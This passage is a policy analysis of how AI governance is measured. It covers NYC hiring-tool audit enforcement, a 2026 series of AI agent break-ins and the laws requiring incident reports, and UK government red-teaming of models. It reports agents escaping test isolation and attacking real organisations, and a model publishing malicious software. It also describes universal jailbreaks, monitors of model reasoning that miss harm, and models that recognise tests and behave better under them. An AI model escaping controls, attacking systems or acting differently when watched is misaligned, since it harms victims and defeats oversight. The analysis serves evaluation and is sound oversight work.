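One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. The law had changed what this employer did, but outsiders couldn't tell it apart from one that ignored the law. Another employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered, so a posted audit doesn't prove that the law applied.

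The sample probably makes posting look more common than it was. The researchers drew it from a list of 511 employers, to which they had added 14 that they already knew had audits from a pilot study. If all 14 were among the 511, about 11 would have ended up among the 391, more than half of the 18 with audits. The rest of the list was mostly employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work.

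The published audits are also a poor guide to how biased the tools are. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. They also said some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. An employer may reasonably fear that a bad ratio would help someone sue it for discrimination, which could cost far more than a fine under Local Law 144.

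Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 90% of those with good results publish them but only 5% of the others do, the public will see 54 good audits and two bad ones. About 96% of published audits will be good, compared with 60% of all audits. If employers became more selective about publishing over time, the tools would seem to be getting fairer even if they hadn't changed.

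### What the Comptroller's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and a blog post by Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe the review in some detail and agree on the main findings. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy offers help with bias audits, so both could gain business if employers expected stricter enforcement.

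The auditors tested how the city handled complaints by calling 311, its general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. They found that 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. RiskTemplate reports that three of the 12 calls were routed correctly. With so few calls, the true share of correctly routed calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

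Test calls are a good way to measure part of the recording share, because the auditors know how many complaints they made and can see how many arrived. If three-quarters of real calls were also lost, the five complaints in the earlier example would fall to one or two. Test calls don't measure how many people never call because they don't know that an employer used a tool.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company posted the results.

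If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department had found about 6% of them. Auditors looking for an agency's failings may be too ready to see violations, and if closer investigation confirmed only five, the department's share would rise to 20%. Even at 20%, the department's finding of one problem in 32 companies is weak evidence that the companies were complying.

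DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. Mayuga had already told the Council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. She described the department's approach as "education-first".

In its reply to the auditors, the department said it didn't believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route and track complaints better, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations without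 them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations the auditors had found, so the number of actual violations among them may never be known.

The department would have received few complaints and found few problems even if violations were common, so neither fact is strong evidence for its claim that violations are rare, though the claim may be true.

### What a second examiner can measure

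When two examiners independently review the same cases, the overlap between their findings can show how much each one misses. Suppose the first finds 20 violations and the second finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The second examiner found 15 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second finds about three-quarters of all violations. If 30 is three-quarters of the total, there are about 40 violations, and the first examiner found half of them. Together they found 35 different violations, so neither found about five of them.

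As with successive inspections of a car or an aeroplane, the estimate will be too low if some violations are much harder to find than others. It also requires a reasonable amount of overlap between the two sets of findings. In New York the department found only one problem, so the overlap could be at most one, which is too little to estimate how many violations the Comptroller's staff missed. The staff found many problems that the department had missed, but the total number of violations remains unknown.

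All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither examiner could see a violation that leaves no public trace. If 100 employers were breaking the law, 20 with faulty published audits and 80 by using a covered tool and publishing nothing, a perfect review of published audits would find only the first 20. The department could go from finding one violation to finding all 20 and still miss 80% of the employers breaking the law. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here an employer can keep itself out of the sample by not publishing an audit.

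A second examiner sometimes needs to measure something the first did not. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US standards institute, NIST, regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how its accuracy varied between demographic groups. NIST began to do so after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men, a difference that repeating its original tests would not have revealed.

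New York's reliance on complaints is not unusual. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that public inspections tend to follow a complaint or a risk assessment, because regulators lack the resources to inspect everyone. Complaints should work better where victims can see the violation, such as an unguarded machine or a missing day's pay, than in hiring, where applicants can't see how much weight an employer gave to a score.

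The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, also relies largely on complaints. In 2023 it settled its first case over algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected all older applicants. Such a rule is much easier to notice than a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men, because no single applicant could detect that difference from a rejection.

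People inside a company may know more than applicants do. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that checks on AI developers' training data disclosures may have to start with complaints from data workers or suppliers who know that a disclosure is false. In hiring, recruiters know whether they follow a tool's ranking, and vendors know who their customers are. Encouraging them to come forward could reveal violations that applicants never see, though both groups have reasons to stay silent.

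### Since the audit

The department has changed considerably in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and that autumn it issued a policy statement warning against harmful uses of algorithms. The department's largest settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring tools. According to Hoodline (2026), a bill introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight with its own complaints portal.

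If these changes work, recorded violations should rise, because more applicants will know where to complain and better-trained staff will examine the audits. An evaluator will then need to know how much of the rise is due to closer scrutiny. One inexpensive test would be to give the new staff copies of the same 32 companies' audits, mixed with others and without the earlier findings. Since the old documents would be unchanged, any increase in problems found would have to come from the examiners.

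To find employers that publish nothing, the department would have to choose employers at random, ask each whether it uses a hiring tool, and check how its recruiters use the results. Sources disagree about whether it can do this. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law permits proactive enforcement. WilmerHale says that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but discusses this power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law. If the department can't compel answers, the employers with the most to hide will be the least likely to reply, and the department will learn little about them even from a random sample.

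## AI incident reports: more harm or more disclosure

Unlike an employer in New York, which knows whether it uses a hiring tool, an AI developer may not know that one of its systems has broken into someone else's computers, because the only trace may be in logs that nobody has read.

Until July 2026, the public knew of no break-ins of this kind involving AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. By the end of September, it knew of seven, at three leading American developers: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Agents might have become much more dangerous over the summer, or companies might have started to look for break-ins and admit to them.

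### Two dates for every incident

| Case | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September |
| Anthropic: three incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | From April | 30 July |
| Google | May | September |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | September |
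| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | July |

All four Anthropic incidents happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents discovered. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

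OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal while researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI models also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after escaping from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

Sorting the seven cases by date gives two very different trends:

| | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2026 | At least 4 | 0 |
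| July–September 2026 | At most 3 | 7 |

At least four of the seven incidents had happened by the end of June, when the public count was still zero. The exact split is uncertain because Anthropic dates only the earliest of its first three incidents to April.

Counts by date of occurrence also mislead, because they always understate the most recent months. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page files the Medicare case under 18 June, the day it happened. A June count made in August would have missed the case, which was in the database by October. So although none of the seven break-ins happened after July, that is little reason to think August and September were free of them.

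Epidemiologists face the same problem when doctors report infections late, and they correct for it using past delays. If 30% of incidents usually become public within a month, and three incidents from last month are public so far, the best estimate of that month's total is ten. This correction works only if delays are stable, and they changed in July 2026, when companies began to search their old logs.

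### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent attacking its systems. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask if the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that its own models had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

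That announcement led Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. It looked through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The two victims it could contact had not noticed the break-ins.

The fourth incident emerged in August. While Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

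Anthropic's count therefore rose from zero to three and then to four, although all four incidents had already happened. The whole increase came from a rise in the share of incidents that were recorded.

Scrutiny's contribution is less clear in the other cases. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in in August while checking its models for misaligned activity, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted the check, but doesn't prove it. Regulators were also paying more attention. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Britain's data protection regulator was monitoring developments after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and the country's AI minister was open to regulation. Of the seven cases, Hugging Face's own announcement exposed one, and the search that followed exposed Anthropic's four. The Medicare and Google cases may have come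 out for the same reason or for others.

The true rate may have risen too. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, but the earliest break-in it found dates from January 2026. If its scans covered 2025 as thoroughly as 2026, this gap would be modest evidence that newer models or increased testing led to more break-ins.

The searches may also have missed incidents. The large scan detected all four known incidents, but a scan that caught only half of serious incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Its designers also knew about those four in advance. Outside reviewers may see even less. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, which excluded the Medicare break-in of 18 June. METR's later agreement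 with Anthropic extends to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

The cases aren't independent. One outside supplier built all four exercises that went wrong at Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions the outlet's own summer report of breaches at three AI labs linked to one vendor. If a single supplier's mistake caused several incidents, counting each separately overstates the evidence about AI developers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* similarly warned in the summer that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

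### Who has to report what

Reporting laws should make the record more complete, but each covers different incidents and gives companies a different amount of time.

| Law | Incidents covered | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
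| EU AI Act and its code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
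| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California's approach | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Australia's planned law | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | The government | Not yet set |

The EU has postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code of practice, which sets the deadlines for these models, is voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed it must still report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

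Few of the seven break-ins clearly fall under California's definition. Entering someone else's database counts only if it leads to injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The clause on deception might apply to a model that escapes its developer's controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A state official could therefore receive no reports in a year when agents broke into several organisations.

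The EU's code is broader because it covers cyberattacks. However, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, argue that European rules don't apply to a model that is still being tested. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express.

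Australia did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that reporting was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that could impose penalties and independently evaluate models. Developers would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so as of late 2026 the duty to notify is still a proposal.

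A deadline would have solved only part of the Medicare problem. The break-in happened on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. It e-mailed a general address at a government agency on 10 September, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that cites the BBC. At least 44 of the 84 days between the break-in and the e-mail passed before OpenAI knew. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the e-mail forward by 7 to 37 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The message then took several more days to reach the national cybersecurity centre.

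Because the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that rarely reads its logs has less to report than one that reads them carefully. Australia may soften this incentive not to look for incidents. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, though that helps only with incidents they have already found.

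### What the laws will publish, and when anyone will review them

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incident reports each year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's new office will also report annually. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the incident reports it receives. In Australia, developers may have to publish their safety frameworks. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing a Guardian report, lists this among six possible duties.

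An anonymised yearly total will be hard to interpret. If California reports two incidents for 2026 and five for 2027, readers won't know whether the extra three happened in 2027, whether one developer accounts for all of them, or how many transcripts anyone searched. Adding the date of each incident and the number of transcripts searched would make the totals far more useful without naming anyone.

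The scheduled reviews may not settle the matter. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029. The Act sets no date for revising the code of practice and only requires the AI Office to encourage revisions where appropriate. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the definitions in the state's law need updating, but that review doesn't assess whether the law has reduced harm. Neither state's law has an expiry date, so neither legislature will have to decide whether to renew it, as Congress had to with chemical plant regulation.

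### Thirty requests for information

The Commission already says its rules are working because they have forced AI companies to hand over information. By October 2026 it had sent the companies more than 30 requests for information, on subjects including copyright, cybersecurity and safety. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and said people could feel safe at home in Europe because of them.

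The thirty requests show how active the Commission has been, not whether harm has fallen. Their number was bound to rise after August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Regnier declined to give details of what the companies had handed over, so outsiders can't judge whether it was new or useful.

The Commission can reasonably reply that a regulator can't reduce risks it doesn't know about, and that before the Act a developer could refuse to answer questions. Requests for information can lead to investigations, and then to large fines or even bans. Two months after the powers began, it would be unfair to demand proof that harm had fallen. Companies that expect questions may also take more care before anyone asks, and no count of enforcement would include this deterrence.

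That reply supports a narrower claim, that the law gives the Commission access to information it needs. Even that claim has to be checked against what companies would have shared anyway. Britain gets access to some models before release under a voluntary arrangement, while the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls. To show that its requests matter, the Commission could publish how many led a company to change something and how many produced information the company had previously refused to give. The Commission has the power to request information, but its AI Office has only about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few.

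### A study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz seem to offer stronger evidence in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), and their findings are much less favorable to the law. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that didn't fit. They then searched the public reports for keywords suggesting that companies had met various legal duties. In 77.1% of the incidents, or about 370, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale.

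This doesn't show that 77.1% of the companies broke the law. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems covered by EU law, while the database includes incidents from around the world. The duty also hadn't taken effect when the study appeared, so none of the 480 incidents could have involved a breach of Article 72. It was originally due to start in August 2026, and the EU has since postponed it.

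Mumtaz and colleagues found positive evidence of continuous monitoring in 9.4% of incidents. This figure might tell us how much monitoring companies did voluntarily, but public reports are a poor way to find out. A journalist who writes about a chatbot giving dangerous advice has little reason to mention the developer's monitoring system. If reports always mentioned monitoring when it existed, 9.4% of the systems had it, but if they mentioned it only one time in ten, 94% did. A nuclear inspector's clean records are ambiguous in the same way, because either the plant is safe or the inspector is poor at finding problems.

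Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing documents from missing safeguards and include a category for insufficient evidence, but they apply that category inconsistently. They put 92.2% of the incidents covered by the EU's data protection law in it, yet treat the absence of evidence about monitoring as non-compliance with the AI Act.

Counting only public incidents also makes monitoring look rarer than it is. Suppose 1,000 faults arise in monitored systems and 1,000 in unmonitored ones, and monitoring catches 95% of faults before the public notices. The public will hear of 50 incidents from monitored systems and 1,000 from unmonitored ones. About 95% of public incidents will involve no monitoring, although half the faults arose in monitored systems.

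Mumtaz and colleagues found that, of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, 87.5% met the monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. They warn that the first group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the comparison is largely circular. Their test for compliance with Article 72 uses the way the incident was detected, so an incident that a company's own monitoring caught will nearly always pass.

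A better study would choose some of the 480 incidents at random and ask the companies for their monitoring records from before each incident. The study could not classify companies that refused, but records from the rest would show how often monitoring existed without any public record of it.

### Too few developers for an experiment

OSHA's lottery worked because it covered thousands of workplaces, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, which severely limits what an experiment can show.

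Suppose a regulator oversees six developers and picks three at random for monthly checks of their logs. At the end of the year, those three have the three lowest incident rates, the best result possible. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if the checks had no effect, a random draw would still have picked exactly those three one time in 20. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 0.05. A two-sided test, which allows for checks doing harm, can't produce a p-value below 0.10.

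With three developers in each group, the result would only just reach the usual threshold for significance even if the policy eliminated every incident, and one exception would make it nonsignificant. Eight developers split evenly would allow 70 possible assignments and a minimum p-value of 0.014, but a regulator can't create more developers. Checks on one group would probably also change what the other group did, since one company's announcement in July led another to search its logs within two days.

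Incidents are scarce as well. If break-ins average four a year, about 9% of years will have one or none by chance alone. A legislator who saw such a year after a new law took effect could easily credit the law with the drop.

Comparing states whose laws start on different dates can miss a law's effect, because a developer normally trains one model and sells it in every state. Suppose an evaluator compares the change in incidents in California in 2026 with the change in New York, where the duty begins a year later. If developers improve their security everywhere because of the Californian law, and incidents fall by 20% in each state, the evaluator will find no difference between the states and wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

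It isn't obvious which state an incident belongs to. The Medicare break-in involved a Californian company and an Australian victim, and the agent's computers could have been anywhere.

A simple before-and-after comparison would be no more reliable, because developers have been changing their practices for their own reasons. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, which temporarily removed them as a source of incidents, and has since set requirements for outside suppliers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans for stronger isolation of the company's research systems, which should reduce break-ins, and for more monitoring, which should reveal more of those that occur. New York's law takes effect a few months after these changes, so if incidents fall in 2027, it will be only one of several possible causes.

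### Better ways to count

An AI developer that keeps its logs can search last year's and this year's in the same way, which should keep the share of incidents that gets recorded constant. Factories can't do this for injuries, because nobody can go back and watch last year's. Anthropic could make this comparison with its scan of 481 million transcripts, provided the scan covers each month equally and Anthropic repeats it unchanged.

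The method could still become less reliable as models change. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitors treated the harm as not real. A search for actions, such as a connection to an outside address, should be harder to mislead than a search for stated intentions.

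Counts also need a denominator, because companies run far more agents each year. If incidents rise by 50% while the number of runs triples, the rate per run has halved. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about four per 100,000. Dividing the final total of seven by all 481 million transcripts gives a rate nearly 3,000 times lower, for almost the same events. The smaller group is more informative because its runs could have reached the internet, whereas many of the 481 million transcripts came from tasks where that wasn't possible. A regulator should fix the denominator in advance so that companies can't choose the one that gives the lowest rate.

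Comparisons between developers also need a fixed definition of an incident, because counting runs, victims or announcements could produce different rankings. Anthropic counts seven runs as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. It counts the malicious package as one incident, although the package ran on 15 systems. Its count also leaves out a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

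Classifications by cause are even less stable. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A law that required reports only of misaligned behaviour might not have covered these cases in July but would have by September. It is safer to define a reportable incident by what happened, such as unauthorised access to an outside system, and determine the cause later.

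Some harms have no single event to count. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the AI Act's draft reporting guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. Their examples include pricing programs at German fuel stations that reacted to one another until prices rose. They also objected that the draft gave users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. California's law does require a channel for members of the public.

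Near misses would give evaluators more data than break-ins do. An example would be a test that was accidentally connected to the internet but in which the model attacked nobody. Near misses are probably much more common, and companies should find them less embarrassing to report. But a rise in reported near misses may only mean that people are more willing to report them, as with minor events at French reactors. Near misses are most useful alongside evidence that a developer can't easily hide.

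Victims can supply that second measure. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Other organisations also held evidence of the Mythos 5 incident. A security company's scanner had installed the package that the model published, and the public registry hosting the package removed it automatically. These records don't depend on a developer's honesty, but they miss a lot. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything, and a victim may not be able to tell an AI agent from a human hacker. Still, if victims notice a roughly constant share of break-ins, their reports could show whether a rise in developers' reports reflects more harm.

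Random checks of logs are the closest equivalent to the IRS's random tax audits, but they are a poor way to find very rare events. Anthropic's first pass left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If an auditor read a million of them at random and found no break-ins, the usual 95% upper limit would be three per million, which still allows for about 1,400 break-ins among the 472 million. A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate how often tests have internet access they shouldn't, if that happens in one run in 100. The auditor could sample flagged transcripts at a higher rate, as long as every transcript had a known chance of selection.

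Australia could use these methods before its law begins by asking each developer to search its 2026 logs for unauthorised access to outside systems. All developers would use the same definition and search method, and report how many runs they searched. Repeating the search after the regulator opens would give a comparison that new reporting duties had not distorted. It would not prove that the regulator caused any improvement, since developers are changing their security anyway. But if Australia waits until reporting becomes compulsory, its first figures will probably show a surge of incidents, with no earlier figures for comparison.

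## Government testing of AI models: when tests change what is tested

AI companies' logs show what their agents have already done. Governments can also test models themselves, often before release, which should give them evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report. But when government testers find a weakness, they usually tell the developer, who tries to fix it, so the next test result depends partly on what the last test found.

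### Testers without a regulator's powers

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. By the end of 2025 its staff had examined more than 30 of the most capable models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). They give models tasks in hacking, chemistry and biology, and measure how much the models help people who aren't experts. They also act as attackers, trying to get a model to help with something it should refuse.

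Developers usually release their models with filters that block dangerous behaviour. When the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in its own testing, it explained that it can switch these filters off for some tests. Tests without the filters measure what the model can do, while tests with them measure how well the safeguards keep the public from misusing those abilities. A better filter therefore improves the safeguard results without changing what the model can do.

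AISI's American counterpart is part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By May 2026 the centre had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026).

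Neither body can demand access, fine a developer or stop a release. This helps measurement in one way, because a developer that risks no penalty has less reason to hide its weaknesses. But a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating, while a nuclear plant can't refuse its inspectors.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to defeat them. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, and they have found one for every system they have tested. AISI reports that the time they needed in tests on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024–2025.

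The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI describes it more cautiously. It doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer, and safeguards vary widely between developers. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the testers who act as attackers), gives some other times in *State of Jailbreaks*.

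| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 42 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, biological misuse and other harmful subjects | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

If the earlier system came from a developer with weak safeguards and the later one from a developer with strong safeguards, a tenfold difference could appear even though neither developer had improved. Switching the test from general harmful requests to biological ones would have a larger effect, making an unchanged model appear to have improved 30-fold.

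Luck also affects how quickly someone finds a weakness. Suppose each time comes from a single search, and search times vary like the wait for a rare random event (an exponential distribution). Two equally secure systems would then produce a ratio of at least 42, in this direction, about one time in 43, and the 95% range for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. These figures are only a rough guide, because the testers already knew a publicly available attack that worked on the earlier system and hardly had to search.

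That detail also suggests how a small fix could greatly increase the time a tester needs. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses, including a publicly known one that a tester can exploit in 10 minutes. If the developer blocks only that one, the tester has to find another, which takes seven hours. The time has risen 42-fold, but 19 weaknesses remain, so the increase doesn't show that the model is 42 times as safe. The fix is still worth having because it stops everyone who can only copy a known attack, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to find a new one.

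Testers also improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems. If new tools make testers twice as fast and a model still takes seven hours, its safeguards are about twice as strong as those of a model that took seven hours before. This makes AISI's later results hard to compare with its earlier ones. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is slightly less than seven hours, but the test covered a different subject, and the testers may have had better tools. Davies calls the time to defeat a model a "pretty rough metric".

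The same problem affects tests of what models can do. When AISI improved one leading model's instructions and tools, the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Someone comparing the two scores would have seen progress even though the model itself hadn't changed.

### Who made the safeguards stronger?

Even if safeguards have improved as much as the times indicate, the institute may be responsible for little of the improvement. Developers have their own security teams and their own reason to strengthen safeguards, because a chatbot that helped someone build a weapon would be a disaster for the company that sold it.

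AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better without extra work. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Both AISI and Davies attribute the gains in resistance mainly to companies' work on their defences, such as training models to refuse and adding separate programs to monitor for harmful exchanges.

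An agency that gives others the credit is usually more believable than one that claims it, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on these companies for access, which gives it a reason to be generous. The companies' work also isn't separate from AISI's. Davies describes working with OpenAI on GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its filters, "finding, reporting, working together to fix" a number of attacks. In its review of 2025, AISI says it helped fix critical vulnerabilities and that its biological tests with the two companies revealed dozens.

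The number of vulnerabilities AISI finds is a measure of its activity, like a count of factory inspections. AISI's effect depends on which vulnerabilities developers would otherwise have missed or fixed later. If AISI's tests led a company to fix 40 vulnerabilities before release, but the company would have fixed 30 of them by then anyway, AISI contributed 10 fixes to the released model. A company that expects an expert attack may also strengthen its safeguards beforehand, and a list of fixes would not include that effect.

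### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of tests in which a model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves as often as it does in ordinary use. Let m be how often it misbehaves in use and q the share of tests it recognises. Then

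recorded failure rate = m × (1 − q)

This has the same form as R = Y × d, with 1 − q as the recording share. If q rises from 2% to 20.6%, the recording share falls from 98% to 79.4%, so recorded failures fall by 19% even though the model is no safer in use. For a model that misbehaves 20% of the time, the pass rate would rise from 80.4% to 84.1%.

An evaluator who knew what share of tests a model recognises could correct for it by dividing the failure rate by the share it doesn't recognise. The greater danger is that a model recognises tests without saying so. If a model passes 95% of its tests, including every one it recognises, and recognises 20.6% of them, it misbehaves in about 6% of the rest. If it actually recognises 80% and mentions this only occasionally, the same pass rate is compatible with misbehaviour in 25% of ordinary use.

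These are worst cases, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. The 20.6% also comes from a single training run, so it isn't an estimate for the models on sale in 2026. Newer evidence shows what an agent can find out about where it is running, but not how often it does. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. An agent that knows it is at AISI can easily guess that it is being tested.

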